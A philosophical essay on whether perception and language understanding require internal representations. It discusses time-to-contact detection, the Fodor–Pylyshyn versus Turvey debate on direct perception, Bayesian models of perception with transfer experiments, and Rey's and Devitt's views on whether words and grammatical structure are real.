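A ball's time to contact with someone's head depends on its distance and its speed, neither of which the eye measures directly. But the time can be found from the ball's image alone. If an object of width W is at a distance D, it takes up a visual angle of about W/D radians. If it approaches at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of about Wv/D². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

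(W/D) ÷ (Wv/D²) = D/v,

which is the time to contact if the speed stays constant. The width has cancelled out.

An image that takes up 0.02 radians and is growing at 0.01 radians per second therefore means contact in 2 seconds. It might come from a ball 20 centimetres wide, 10 metres away and approaching at 5 metres per second, or from a motorcycle 1 metre wide, 50 metres away and approaching at 25 metres per second.

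A nervous system wouldn't need to perform a division. A sensor could respond to the logarithm of the image's size, and a second component to how fast the sensor's output was changing. The second component's output would then be the image's rate of growth divided by its size, which is one over the time to contact, or 0.5 per second in this example. In 1992 Wang and Frost found cells in pigeons' brains that respond at a nearly fixed time before an approaching object would hit the bird, whatever the object's size and speed.

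The ratio gives the wrong arrival time if the object's speed changes. If a falling ball has 10 metres to go and is moving at 5 metres per second, the ratio gives 2 seconds, but gravity will bring the ball down in about 1. A cyclist at the same distance and speed who brakes evenly, stopping just as she reaches the observer, will take 4 seconds. The ratio is also wrong if the object changes size, as a balloon does while someone inflates it.

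Some experiments suggest that people use the ratio even when it gives the wrong time to contact. In 1983 Lee and his colleagues had people leap up to punch falling balls, and found that the timing of their movements fitted the ratio better than the true time to contact. In 1991 Savelsbergh, Whiting and Bootsma had people catch a glowing ball in the dark. Sometimes the ball shrank as it approached, which made the ratio too large, and people then closed their hands later. The delay was smaller than it would have been if they had relied on the ratio alone.

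Other results are harder to explain by the ratio alone. DeLucia reported in 1991 that people watching a simulated approach often judged that a large, distant object would arrive before a small, near one, when the small one would have arrived first. If they had used only the ratio, size would have made no difference. McIntyre and colleagues reported in 2001 that astronauts in orbit prepared too early to catch a ball launched towards them from above. The ball moved at constant speed, so the ratio would have given the right arrival time, but the astronauts acted as though gravity would speed the ball up. The ratio therefore seems to be at most one of several things people use, along with apparent size and what they have learned about falling objects.

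### What can a perceiver pick up?

Fodor and Pylyshyn criticize Gibson in their 1981 paper, but they don't object to devices like the planimeter. They accept that a speedometer can register a rate without comparing remembered positions, and that filters and templates could respond directly to patterns spread over space and time. They even allow that detecting a system's present state can amount to detecting its history, if a law connects the two. They credit Gibson with showing that psychologists can't simply assume that vision starts from points of light at an instant.

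Fodor and Pylyshyn object that, without some limit on what a perceiver can "pick up", Gibson can explain any feat of perception by saying that the perceiver picked up the relevant property. Even Berenson's ability to recognize Leonardos could be explained this way. They argue that the limits Gibson suggests do not work. He says that animals perceive ecological properties, such as being edible, and not properties such as being made of atoms, but his only test for an ecological property is that animals can perceive it. He also says that the organ of vision is the whole system of eyes, head and body. If that system includes the brain, it picks up whatever the person can see, so this sets no limit either.

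Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore limit pickup to what transducers can respond to, which in vision means properties of the light. Gibson then has to explain how people get from the light to the layout, and he says they pick up the information about the layout that the light contains. But by his definition, one thing contains information about another exactly when the two are correlated, and a correlation can't act on an eye. Only the light can, through properties such as its wavelength. Fodor and Pylyshyn give the example of a bird that flies into a window when a person might see the glass from the same light. They think the person sees it because she knows more about windows and uses that knowledge to infer the window from the light.

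They also describe a sailor called Smith who is lost at sea on a foggy evening. The sky clears and he sees the Pole Star. If he takes it to be the Pole Star, he knows roughly which way is north and heads for port, but if he takes it to be a firefly, he is still lost. The light is the same in both cases, so a theory that mentions only the light can't explain what he does next.

### The reply from ecological laws

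Fodor and Pylyshyn had granted that if there were laws about shoes, there could be shoe detectors. In the same volume of the journal, the psychologists Michael Turvey, Robert Shaw, Edward Reed and William Mace replied that there are laws about affordances, which hold at the scale of an organism and its environment, even if they don't appear in physics textbooks.

Turvey and his colleagues give the example of the marsh periwinkle, a snail that lives among plants on the shore. When the rising tide touches it, the snail uses sight to reach the nearest stem and climbs it. They suggest that one law connects a pattern in the light with an upright, opaque surface of a certain size, and that another connects such a surface with being climbable by a snail. Together, the laws connect the pattern with being climbable, so the snail can respond to the pattern without having a concept of climbing or making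 an inference.

The same stems are also obstacles, so Turvey and his colleagues need to explain how the light could specify "climbable" rather than "obstacle". They draw on Dretske, who argues that a law relates properties to each other, not the sets of things that have them. For example, it is a law that diamonds have a refractive index of 2.419. If diamonds happened to be the only things mined from a rock called kimberlite, everything mined from kimberlite would also have that refractive index, but that would not be a law. So a law could connect one feature of the light with being climbable and another with being an obstacle, even though the same stems are both.

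This allows for ecological laws but doesn't show that the snail's marsh has any. Optics may guarantee that a stem produces a certain pattern, but the snail needs the converse, that only something climbable produces it. A strip of black tissue paper hanging in the marsh might produce the same pattern but would tear under the snail's weight. Turvey and his colleagues point out that laws apply only where the properties they relate occur. Laws about electron orbits, for instance, don't apply in the core of the sun, because atoms there have lost their electrons. But in the marsh with the tissue paper, the pattern occurs without anything climbable. To save the law, they would have to add the condition that no tissue paper is present, and then the law looks much like the correlation behind a good proxy.

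They treat illusions in a similar way. A straight stick half under water looks bent, and they ask how else it should look, given what water does to light. In a later defence of direct perception, Favela and a colleague likewise argue that the problem of illusion disappears once we consider how a creature engages with its environment. This approach explains why the stick looks bent, but not why someone who has never put a stick in water may believe it is bent while someone who has done so many times does not.

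Turvey and his colleagues object that someone who infers a stem from the light must already have the hypothesis that there is a stem, and so must be able to think about stems. If she acquired that ability by inference, she needed earlier hypotheses to do it, and so on without end. They conclude that the theory of inference presupposes intelligence that it can never explain. It is fair to ask for an account of where concepts come from. But evolution might have built in the first concepts or rules without inferring anything, and creatures that had them could then make inferences.

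### How much each side establishes

Fodor and Pylyshyn show that besides naming a pattern in the light, we need to say what in the animal responds to it and why the same light affects a sailor and a landlubber differently. They don't show that the process between the light and the response must be an inference. They say that inference is the only proposal in the field, but a logarithmic sensor wired to an eyelid could make an animal blink just before a fly hit its eye, without any part of the circuit representing that growing images go with approaching flies.

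Fodor and Pylyshyn might call that an inference too. They discuss vision scientist Shimon Ullman's result that an observer can work out a moving object's three-dimensional shape from enough views of it, if the object is rigid and the observer can match its points across views. They insist that the observer still infers the shape from the light, even if the two are perfectly correlated. But if every reliable process that leads from one property to another is an inference, then a thermostat infers the temperature from the bend in its metal strip, and calling something an inference no longer shows that it involves representations.

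Gibson's side establishes that light contains patterns more informative than points of intensity, and that some of them could guide movement without any description of the layout. Stoffregen and Bardy (2001) point out that specification is a claim about patterns of energy before they reach any sense organ. So we can use geometry to check that the ratio specifies time to contact for a rigid object coming straight at the eye at constant speed. But we need experiments to find out whether an animal uses the ratio, and for people the results are mixed.

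The two sides also mean different things by "perception". For Fodor and Pylyshyn, perception leads to beliefs, such as Smith's belief about the star. For Turvey and his colleagues, it is whatever keeps an animal's movements adjusted to its surroundings, and they accept that people also make inferences. Smith's case is therefore not a counterexample to their theory, though the theory doesn't explain how he gets home.

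### Does the wheel's reading represent area?

As with the surveyor's instrument, the planimeter's reading represents something to its user, in this case an engineer planning a reservoir, but nothing inside the device uses the reading.

Nicholas Shea's test for content supports this verdict. According to Salay's *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them* (2021), Shea holds that an internal state has content if a system exploits the state's correlation with something to reach a goal that it pursues persistently and despite obstacles. A rat that gets to the same place by different routes, depending on what is in its way, passes. A thermostat fails because it has no other way of doing its job if one part breaks, and the planimeter fails because it doesn't pursue a goal.

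Salay doubts that even the rat's success shows that it has real internal content. She objects that Shea compares representational explanations only with explanations that trace the physical causes link by link. He leaves out other accounts of the whole system, such as those of dynamical systems theory, which describe how the system's overall state changes over time without mentioning content.

Suppose we build a planimeter into a gardening robot. The robot drives round the edge of a flower bed, and the wheel's final position determines how much seed, water and compost it fetches. If the wheel skids on wet leaves, the robot fetches too little of all three. The wheel works exactly as it did on the engineer's desk, but its reading now does much of what a representation does, because the robot uses it in place of the area, for several purposes, when the bed is out of reach.

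So whether a reading is a representation depends on what the rest of the system does with it, however the device arrives at it, in one smart step or by a long calculation. A time-to-contact signal that only triggers a blink is a link in a causal chain, like the current in the ticket machine. If a goalkeeper's brain uses the signal to choose between diving, jumping and staying put, the case for calling it a representation is much better, even if the signal comes straight from the ratio. Runeson's mechanisms are therefore an alternative to calculating a relation from its parts, and they can be part of a system that represents the relation.

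### Properties that no pattern specifies

A smart device needs a pattern to respond to. Turvey and Carello (1985) contrast the relation between a moving car and the flow of light it produces, which depends on the laws of optics, with the relation between a car and its licence, which depends only on convention. If the licence expired at midnight, the car reflects the same light this morning as it did yesterday, so no instrument that responds only to that light could detect that the licence has expired.

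Looking for longer sometimes helps. The Ames room is a distorted room that looks normal through a peephole, and a visitor who walks around inside it soon discovers its real shape. Turvey and his colleagues rightly stress that animals outside laboratories can nearly always take another look. But no amount of looking at a perfectly forged banknote will reveal who printed it. A shop assistant could telephone the bank, but then she would be responding to what a clerk said, and no law of acoustics connects the sound of the clerk's voice with the note's history.

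A single device can also fail to detect a property because too many stimulus patterns accompany it. For example, Ruth can find out that her shirt is crumpled by sight, by touch or by being told over the telephone. On Runeson's account, each of these ways of finding out would need its own device, which someone would have to invent.

Some stimuli fit more than one state of affairs, but people perceive only one. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe a 1970 experiment in which Richard Warren replaced a single speech sound in a recorded word with a cough. Listeners heard the whole word, with a cough in the background. The same cough can replace the "t" in "determine" or the "c" in "escape", and people will hear whichever sound is missing. They can hear what is really on the tape when it is played more slowly, as Gibson would expect, but at normal speed they hear a "t" that isn't there.

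## Probabilistic inference: estimating what the input leaves open

When a cough replaces the "t" in "determine", listeners still hear a "t", even though the cough could have replaced a different sound. Vision constantly faces the same difficulty. A small coffee cup nearby and a large one far away can project the same image. Rescorla points out in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* that the same pattern of light and shade could come from a bump lit from above or a hollow lit from below. Vision scientists call the task of working back from an image to its cause the inverse problem.

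In the nineteenth century, the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that the perceptual system uses unconscious inference to work out what the input leaves open. Many psychologists now think that this inference is probabilistic, and Rey gives a similar explanation of how people hear speech sounds. If they are right, perception has to weigh several possible causes of the input, which seems to require representing them.

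### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, gives the probability that a hypothesis H is true in the light of some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of getting this evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the overall probability of getting the evidence, whichever hypothesis is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than it is overall.

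Take the man looking down the hall, whose retinal image could come from a receding checkerboard floor or from an upright board. Suppose that 80 per cent of the patterned surfaces he meets recede and 20 per cent stand upright. Suppose also that a receding surface produces an image like this one 60 per cent of the time, and an upright one 10 per cent of the time. Then

- receding surface: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
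- upright surface: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

The image has a total probability of 0.50, so the probability that the surface recedes is 0.48 / 0.50, or 0.96.

If he takes a job in a tile showroom where four out of five patterned surfaces are upright display boards, the prior for a receding surface drops to 0.2. If each kind of surface still produces such images as often as before, the two products are 0.12 and 0.08, and the posterior is only 0.6. He can work this out without learning anything new about images.

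What he should do also depends on what he stands to gain or lose. Suppose striding ahead saves him a minute over feeling his way, but walking into a wooden board delays him by ten. With a posterior of 0.96, striding saves him 0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 10 = 0.56 minutes on average. If the board might be glass and a collision would mean 100 minutes at the hospital, striding loses him about three minutes on average. He should now feel his way, even though he is as sure as before that he is looking at a floor.

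### Why a hypothesis seems to need a representation

To apply the rule, a system has to assign one probability to the hypothesis that the surface is receding and another to the hypothesis that it is upright. The image can't stand for either hypothesis, because it is the same under both. So the system apparently needs one internal state that stands for a receding surface and another that stands for an upright one. If so, it represents both the property it is trying to estimate and the alternative it rejects.

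Rescorla develops this argument from models that psychologists actually use. One of them, published by Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson in 2002, explains several illusions of motion by a prior that favours slow speeds. In a simple version, the prior is a bell curve centred on zero, and the estimated speed is the measured speed multiplied by

prior variance / (prior variance + measurement variance).

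Suppose the prior variance is 9 and the eye measures a speed of 6 degrees per second. If the object stands out clearly from its background, the measurement might have a variance of 1, and the estimate is 5.4. If the object is faint and the measurement has a variance of 9, the estimate is 3. People do see faint objects as moving more slowly than clear ones.

A similar prior may explain why people in virtual reality often overshoot when they try to travel to a remembered place. If they underestimate their speed, they will think they have covered less ground than they have. The older explanation was that people keep a running total of their movements, as the desert ant does, but gradually lose part of it. In 2018 Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues compared the two explanations by thinning out the visual elements on the ground, which made the evidence of movement less reliable. The loss should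 be the same whether the elements are dense or sparse, but a prior has more influence when the evidence is poor. The participants overshot more when the elements were sparse, as the slow-speed prior implies.

Rescorla argues that this explanation depends on content. The bell curve is only a mathematical function, and psychologists could use the same curve to describe a prior over sizes or distances. If they switched from metres per second to feet per second, they would need a different curve to describe the same prior. So the prior is about speed because its hypotheses represent speeds, not because of the curve.

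He combines this with a realist view of the models. When a Bayesian model explains a wide range of results better than its rivals do, he thinks we have good reason to believe that the brain has states roughly like the model's prior, likelihood and posterior. Physicists believe in subatomic particles on the same grounds. Someone might accept that the brain has these states but deny that they have content, as with Ruth's "state 41". A more radical reply is that there may be no such states.

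### Regularities built into the mechanism

Suppose a spring pulls a speedometer's needle towards zero while a signal from the wheels pushes it up. When the signal is weak, the needle reads too low. The speedometer behaves as if it had a slow-speed prior, but nothing in it represents the fact that most things move slowly, and it doesn't compare one speed with another.

The philosopher Nico Orlandi thinks vision is more like this. In *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*, Orlandi argues that Bayesian models are not good solutions to the inverse problem. On Orlandi's reading, regularities in the surroundings shape how vision works, but the visual system doesn't represent them. Light has come from above for as long as there have been eyes, so natural selection and learning could have produced a visual system that goes straight from a certain shading to seeing a bump, without representing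 either the fact that light usually comes from above or the hollow that this fact rules out. The regularity explains why the system is wired this way, much as the link between cars and people at home explains the courier's habit, but the system doesn't use the regularity as a premise.

A review of Orlandi's book *The Innocent Eye* praises this attention to the structure of the environment but finds the view unconvincing as a rival to theories of inference. Both sides accept the regularities, since a Bayesian also needs them to explain why the priors are good. The two sides disagree about whether the regularities have counterparts inside the system that work as priors.

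Orlandi also objects that Bayesian models don't explain where their priors come from. Rescorla replies that natural selection explained a great deal even though Darwin didn't know how heredity worked. This reply seems right, but the objection has more force when a modeller chooses the prior to fit the results, because then some prior might fit almost any behaviour.

Ned Block supports the sceptical side by citing a 2016 experiment on pea plants by Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh. They divided each plant's roots between two pots that supplied the same average amount of nutrients, one steadily and the other variably. The plants grew more roots in the steady pot when the average was high, and more in the variable pot when it was low. This response is sensible, since a plant that would starve on the average supply has little to lose by taking a risk. But peas have no nervous system, and Block doubts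 that they represent averages or risks. Perhaps evolution gave our visual system its apparently Bayesian behaviour in the same way.

Rescorla agrees that the plants have no degrees of belief. He replies that psychologists have offered Bayesian models of motion perception, with a definite prior and likelihood, that make precise and successful predictions, but nobody has done this for root growth. This is a fair answer to Block, but it concedes a point to critics of the wider argument for representation. How much a pot's supply varies is a non-local property, because it can't be determined from any single moment. The plants are sensitive to this property, and by Rescorla's account that alone gives us no reason to think they are making a probabilistic inference.

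Others question whether a realist reading of the models is justified. In *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018) argue that the Bayesian approach is no simpler or more unifying than other ways of explaining how minds handle uncertainty. If they are right, the comparison with particle physics is too favorable to the Bayesian models.

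### Can people reuse a prior at once?

Rescorla's best evidence is that people's estimates change when their surroundings do. Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) let people see and touch objects in a way that indicated light was coming from an unusual direction, and the shapes they saw in shaded pictures soon changed to match. In Petzschner and Glasauer (2011), people travelled a distance in virtual reality and then tried to reproduce it. Each session used mainly short, medium or long distances, and their estimates drifted towards that session's average. They had no feedback except in a few practice trials, so rewards can't explain the drift.

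On a realist view, the prior has moved to match recent experience. Block answers that whatever behaves like a prior might also behave like a changing prior. Rescorla says that this is only a possibility until someone turns it into a model that explains the results equally well. A model of the drift alone might not be hard to build, though, since we could let the anchor of the speedometer's spring move slowly towards the needle's recent positions.

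Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, proposed a sharper test. Someone could learn to make perfect Bayesian estimates by trial and error, building up a look-up table that lists what to do for each combination of prior and evidence. To find out whether she has done so, we change one ingredient and keep the others fixed. If she has a separate prior, she can combine it at once with a new likelihood or payoff. The man in the hall, if he has a separate prior, should slow down as soon as he hears that the boards are glass. If she has only a table, it has no entry for the new combination, so she needs more practice with feedback.

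Sato and Kording tested a version of this by pairing a familiar likelihood with a newly learned prior. As Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, people first spent 400 trials locating targets drawn from one prior, either narrow or wide, with both precise and vague evidence. Then the prior changed, and for 200 trials they saw only one kind of evidence. When the other kind came back, without feedback, they immediately weighted it differently from before. They had never practised that combination, so a simple table can't explain the change.

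Kiryakova and colleagues made the task harder. Twenty-six people had to find a hidden octopus. A white octopus tended to be in one part of the screen and a black one in another, and one of them kept closer to its usual place. Eight dots, scattered around the octopus's real position, gave a further clue. The best estimate is a weighted average of the centre of the dots and the octopus's usual place. If the dots have variance σ² and the prior has variance τ², the dots should get a weight of

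τ² / (τ² + σ²/8).

After 900 trials in which the dots had a low or medium spread, the experimenters introduced a high spread. For the octopus that moved around more, the weight on the dots should have fallen from about 0.85 at the medium spread to 0.58 at the high one. People did give the widely spread dots slightly less weight, but the difference was not statistically significant. They weren't behaving like someone filling in a table from feedback either, since 600 trials with feedback didn't lower the weight.

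In a second experiment, the instructions mentioned that one octopus tends to stay in a particular area while the other moves quite a bit. The 12 people who read this did give significantly less weight to the new dots than to the medium ones, though still much more than they should have. It is odd that a hint about the octopuses changed how people used the dots if their visual systems had already learned both priors. The hint may have led people to reason about the task, in which case the transfer is weaker evidence about perception.

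People might also fail such a test because they misjudge how reliable the evidence is, even if they combine it with the prior correctly. Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, tried to allow for this. They estimated each person's prior and likelihood from the training trials, then calculated how much that person's weight on the evidence should change for a new combination. The transfer score is the actual change divided by the predicted one, so 1 means full transfer and 0 means none. If someone's weight should fall from 0.8 to 0.6 but falls only to 0.7, the score is 0.5.

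In their task, someone throws a coin into a pond, and the participant places a net where she thinks the coin is, guided by five splashes and by what she has learned about the thrower's aim. In the first experiment, 96 people learned two pairings of thrower and splashes and then met a new pairing of the same throwers and splashes. People who had learned the pairings one after the other scored 0.59 on average, and people who had learned them mixed together scored 0.46, a difference that could easily be chance. In a repeat with 159 people, both groups scored about 0.5. Performance on the new pairing didn't improve from the first ten trials to the last ten, so people weren't learning it as they went along.

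The second experiment tested participants on splashes with an unfamiliar spread. The typical score was about 0.85 when the new spread lay between two familiar ones, but 0.35 when it lay beyond them (0.40 in a repeat). A system with a full model of how splashes arise should do about equally well in both cases. But Lin and colleagues found that a learned linear rule for weighting the splashes would not have transferred beyond the familiar range at all. They also found that a Bayesian model fitted people's responses better than either this rule or a store of remembered examples. They suggest that people learn a shortcut from input to response that approximates Bayesian inference well only where they have had practice.

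The second experiment is weaker because most people relied almost entirely on the splashes, and in that case a small error in measuring the weight can produce a large error in the score, so the researchers had to exclude some participants. Together, the studies count against both a bare look-up table and a visual system that freely recombines accurate priors and likelihoods.

Even perfect transfer wouldn't show that a system represents anything. Suppose two springs pull on a pointer. One runs to the octopus's usual place, and the other, three times as stiff, runs to the centre of the dots, 10 centimetres away. The pointer comes to rest 7.5 centimetres from the usual place, which is the right weighted average if the dots are three times as reliable as the prior. If we replace the stiffer spring with one as weak as the first, the pointer moves at once to 5 centimetres, without training. The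 springs pass the transfer test because one corresponds to the prior and the other to the evidence. A look-up table has no such separate parts. Whether the springs represent anything depends, as with the planimeter, on what the rest of the system does with them.

### A best guess, its uncertainty and a probability

Three claims about a system that makes good estimates are easy to confuse: that it encodes a best guess, that it encodes how uncertain the guess is, and that it represents a probability.

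Rescorla describes a scheme, proposed by neuroscientists, that shows how the first two differ. Each neuron in a group responds most strongly to one value of some quantity, and each spike it fires counts as a vote for that value. The average vote encodes the best guess, and the total number of spikes encodes the uncertainty, with the variance inversely proportional to that total. Suppose that three neurons in the man in the hall prefer 10, 12 and 14 paces. If they fire 5, 10 and 5 spikes, the average vote is 12. If they fire 1, 2 and 1 spikes, the average is still 12, but the variance is five times as large because there are only 4 spikes instead of 20.

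This is only encoding. An experimenter who can read a probability from a brain or a transformer network hasn't yet shown that the system uses it. If the man's legs respond only to the average, the total doesn't affect what he does, even though it varies with the reliability of the image.

The third claim, that a system represents a probability, is stronger than even Rescorla's realism requires. A man who is 96 per cent confident that he is looking at a floor is thinking about a floor, whereas a statistician who believes that 96 per cent of such images come from floors is thinking about a proportion, and is wrong if the proportion is really 70 per cent. On Rescorla's account, the states in a Bayesian model are like the man's confidence. They represent speeds or sizes, and the probabilities measure how strongly the system favours each one. So the visual system could make genuine Bayesian inferences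 without representing any probabilities.

To be sensitive to the distance of the glove, the man needs something in him that varies with that distance. A best guess that controls his legs is enough, even if he always trusts it completely. He needs to encode uncertainty only if his behaviour also depends on how good the evidence is, for instance if he walks more slowly when the hall is foggy or puts out a hand when the board might be glass. Two images can then lead to the same best guess but different behaviour, so they must leave him in different states. Even this may not require much, since the dimness of an image could slow his legs directly, as a proxy for uncertainty.

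The case for full Bayesian inference is stronger if the same measure of confidence affects how fast he walks, whether he looks again, how much he would bet on reaching the glove, and how far he changes his mind when someone tells him about the board. An explanation that mentions only images and leg movements would then need a long list, as it did for Ruth and her shirt. But this evidence is about people who can do all these things, and sensitivity to distance doesn't require any of them.

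## Language: responding to properties that the sound does not have

People respond to whether a word is a verb and to which words form a phrase, but an engineer who measured everything about the sound wave would find no verbs or phrases in it. This makes it less clear what people could be right or wrong about when they respond to language. The man in the hall can be right or wrong about how far away the glove is, because the glove is at a definite distance from him.

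### Sentences that people understand and still reject

English speakers accept "Stories about Caesar terrified Mary." They also accept "Who did stories about Caesar terrify?", which puts a question word in place of Mary. But they reject "Who did stories about terrify Mary?", which does the same with Caesar, even though they know it would mean "Which person is such that stories about him or her terrified Mary?" Rey calls such sentences WhyNots because they make one ask why not.

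Whether a question can leave a gap after "stories about" seems to depend on where the gap falls. "Who did you read stories about?" is fine, and its gap is inside the object of "read". The gap in the bad question is inside the subject of "terrify". Similarly, people can say "John and who will meet Mary?" but not "Who will John and meet Mary?"

Rey adapts a point from the philosopher Leibniz to argue that speakers can't have learned this just by noticing what nobody says. Nobody may ever have said "Stories about Caesar terrified the plumber's tortoise" either, but people accept it at once. They treat the WhyNot as ruled out, not merely as rare. A learner might do better by keeping track of kinds of phrase instead of particular strings of words, but she would then already be sensitive to kinds of phrase. Rey thinks the constraints are innate. Wherever they come from, speakers agree about examples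 they have never met, and their verdicts change when the structure changes. (People also reject some sentences for other reasons, such as the strain on memory, so linguists have to rule those out first.)

A sentence's grammatical structure isn't a physical feature of its sound. "Visiting relatives can be tiresome" sounds the same whether the relatives are visiting or someone is visiting them, but the structure is different. "The guests are eager to eat" and "The guests are easy to eat" differ by only one adjective, but the guests do the eating in the first and are eaten in the second.

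Linguists also posit parts of sentences that make no sound. In "John seems to Bill to want to help himself", the word "himself" should refer back to the subject of "help", but "help" has no pronounced subject. Many linguists therefore posit a silent one, called PRO, which stands for John. Barber (2006), in *Testimony and illusion*, quotes Rey asking what actual thing in the world has this structure when he utters the sentence. Rey answers that nothing he produces in space and time has it.

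### Speech sounds

Dupre explains why phonemes, too, are hard to find in the sound wave. Phonemes are the few dozen sound units, the consonants and vowels, from which a language builds its words, such as the /b/ and /p/ that distinguish "bin" from "pin".

To make either /b/ or /p/, a speaker closes her lips and then opens them. The sounds differ in how soon her vocal cords start to vibrate after air begins to flow. If they start within about 30 milliseconds, people tend to hear /b/, and if they start later, people tend to hear /p/. A delay of 28 milliseconds therefore sounds more like one of 15 than one of 32, although 28 is much closer to 32. The delay can vary smoothly, so the abrupt change is in the listener. But Dupre allows that this is no great difficulty. A device that switched at 30 milliseconds would be an ordinary threshold detector, like a thermostat.

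The physical properties of a phoneme vary with the speaker's age, sex and dialect, with how carefully she is speaking, and with the neighbouring sounds. In "You could buy some", speakers usually end "could" with their lips closed, as for a /b/, because "buy" starts with the lips closed. Listeners still hear "could" with its usual /d/.

In quick speech, "The lad broke the glass" can sound just like "The lab broke the glass". A detector that responds only to the closing of the lips can't distinguish the two words, but a listener who knows the conversation is about a careless boy will hear "lad".

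Speakers of different languages can also hear the same sound differently. English speakers hear the name Mitsubishi as Mit-su-bi-shi, because English words don't normally begin a syllable with "ts". Japanese speakers hear Mi-tsu-bi-shi, because Japanese allows "ts" at the start of a syllable and doesn't allow "t" at the end of one. Dupre sees no pressing reason to say that either group is mistaken. He also points out that hearing a /d/ in "could buy" is not an ordinary error, because a listener who heard the /b/ would be more accurate about the sound but would find it harder to recognise "could".

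### Rey's illusion

Rey applies to grammar his general principle that a system must represent any property it responds to but cannot transduce. A word cannot affect a listener by virtue of being a verb, yet her judgments depend on which words are verbs. Rey concludes that these judgments depend on her representations of words as verbs, which are brain states and can have effects.

This is how Rey would explain the waiter who pushes tables together for a party of seven. But he also holds that verbs, nouns and even words don't exist. In Filosofisk supplement's *An Interview With Georges Rey*, he compares them with the Kanizsa triangle, which is neither on the page nor in the viewer's brain. Only a representation of a triangle exists. Similarly, a speaker intends to utter a word and produces sound waves, and a listener built much like her works out what she intended. Nothing in the waves corresponds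 to the word they both think she uttered.

Linguists sometimes reply that words are in the brain. Rey thinks they are confusing a thing with a representation of it, like confusing dogs with the word "dogs". He says the mistake is easy to miss because a word in the brain sounds less silly than a white triangle in the brain.

Barber describes the speaker and the listener on this view as being in a *folie à deux*, or shared delusion. Conversation still works because they are deluded in the same way. Two people could likewise send each other messages by turning a half-submerged straight stick that they both take to be bent.

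Barber thinks this makes it hard to explain how we learn things from what people tell us. If a clerk tells a traveller that the train leaves at six, the traveller seems to reason from the premise that the clerk uttered a certain sentence. On Rey's view that premise is false, and many philosophers hold that knowledge can't rest on a false premise. Barber argues that the people with the stick can avoid this problem but that Rey can't, because of a difference between words and sticks. He proposes instead that sentences are real, and that the sentence a speaker utters depends on which one she intends her audience to take her to be uttering.

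Rey also argues for representation on the grounds that people can hear, say and think of the same word. The systems for perception, speech and grammar must therefore be able to pass the word between them, but the sound waves that reach the ear have little in common physically with the muscle commands that move the tongue. Rey says that shared content gives the systems the "common coin" they need. A state of the perceptual system and a state of the grammar can both be about the verb "leave", however much they differ physically.

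### What makes a state about a verb?

A state may represent distance because distances normally cause it. If there are no verbs, no verb has ever caused anything, so Rey needs another account of how states represent verbs. He proposes BasicAsymmetries, on which a symbol gets its meaning from the use that explains its other uses. In the example from Dupre's review of Rey's book, people call an aggressive short man "a Napoleon" because they already use the name for Napoleon Bonaparte, whereas their use of it for Bonaparte doesn't depend on its use for aggressive short men. The use for Bonaparte is therefore basic and fixes what the name means.

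Suppose a listener's brain enters the same state when she hears a clearly pronounced /d/ and when she hears the closed lips in "could buy". She may respond this way to the closed lips only because she has a state for clear cases of /d/, while she would respond to the clear cases even if nobody ever slurred a word. If so, the state is about /d/ on Rey's account. Real speech may never contain a perfect case, but Rey can say that the state would occur if the listener heard one. Dupre thinks something similar may be true of perfect cubes.

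This is harder to extend to grammar. Dupre can imagine a world with perfect cubes, but he finds it much harder to say what a world would have to be like for him to perceive accurately that a sentence breaks a rule about "himself". Rey says that nobody has ever encountered a genuine verb phrase. If that is true, Dupre doubts that we have any reason to believe claims about how people would respond to one.

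The philosopher John Collins raises a related objection in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Rey starts with idealised phonemes, which listeners register with some degree of probability and then connect with stored words. PRO has no phonemes, so listeners have nothing to register. Sign languages have nouns, verbs and clauses but no speech sounds. Rey could say that we understand "clause" through its place in a whole theory that also mentions phonemes, but Collins replies that this ties grammar to speech when it ought to be the same for speakers and signers.

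If every representation of a verb is false, accuracy also can't explain why some conversations go well and others badly. With a cup, by contrast, someone picks it up safely because she represents its distance correctly, or knocks it over because she misjudges the distance. Rey's best reply is probably that a conversation goes well when the listener arrives at the word the speaker had in mind. But that is a match between two people rather than between either of them and a verb.

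### Words as real things

Devitt (2023), in *Linguistic Luck*, thinks Rey rejects words too quickly. He holds that nouns, verbs and sentences exist outside the mind and affect what people do. For example, a listener answers a question partly because the noise she heard is a question. Linguists' rules about which noun a pronoun can refer to mention pronouns and nouns, not brains. Devitt infers that grammars are theories of linguistic expressions, not psychological states.

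Devitt compares a grammar to the rules of the honeybee's waggle dance, which directs other bees to food. Karl von Frisch won a Nobel Prize for discovering these rules. They describe the dance, and we can infer from them that something in a competent bee enables it to dance in accordance with them, but not what it is. Devitt thinks we can learn equally little about a speaker's mind from a grammar.

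Devitt thinks a noise is a verb because of its relation to a community's conventions, so being a verb is much like being a genuine banknote. On his view, English speakers hear expressions as having grammatical properties because the expressions "really have those properties". Devitt accepts that WhyNots may reflect innate constraints on which languages people can naturally learn, so they don't refute his view. He denies only that such constraints make grammars theories of the mind.

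Rey would reply that no sound wave has PRO as a part. Devitt can answer that being a question isn't part of the wave either, and that a banknote's authority isn't in its paper. This answer seems fair for ordinary words but less convincing for PRO, a subject that nobody pronounces and few speakers have heard of. Dupre adds that psychologists who study speech wouldn't have to change anything if sentences turned out to contain no such silent parts.

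If Devitt is right, though, grammatical properties are no stranger than the other relational properties that people respond to. We would still have to explain how a listener responds to them, and Devitt thinks she may be able to respond without representing them.

### Could understanding be a brute causal process?

Devitt tentatively suggests that simple associations in a listener's memory link the sounds of words to the parts of thoughts that those words express, so that hearing a word brings the corresponding part of a thought to mind. He extends this to syntax, suggesting that the structure of a spoken sentence prompts a thought with a similar structure. The listener has to pick up clues from the order and types of the words, but Devitt says she can respond to a word as an adjective without representing it as one.

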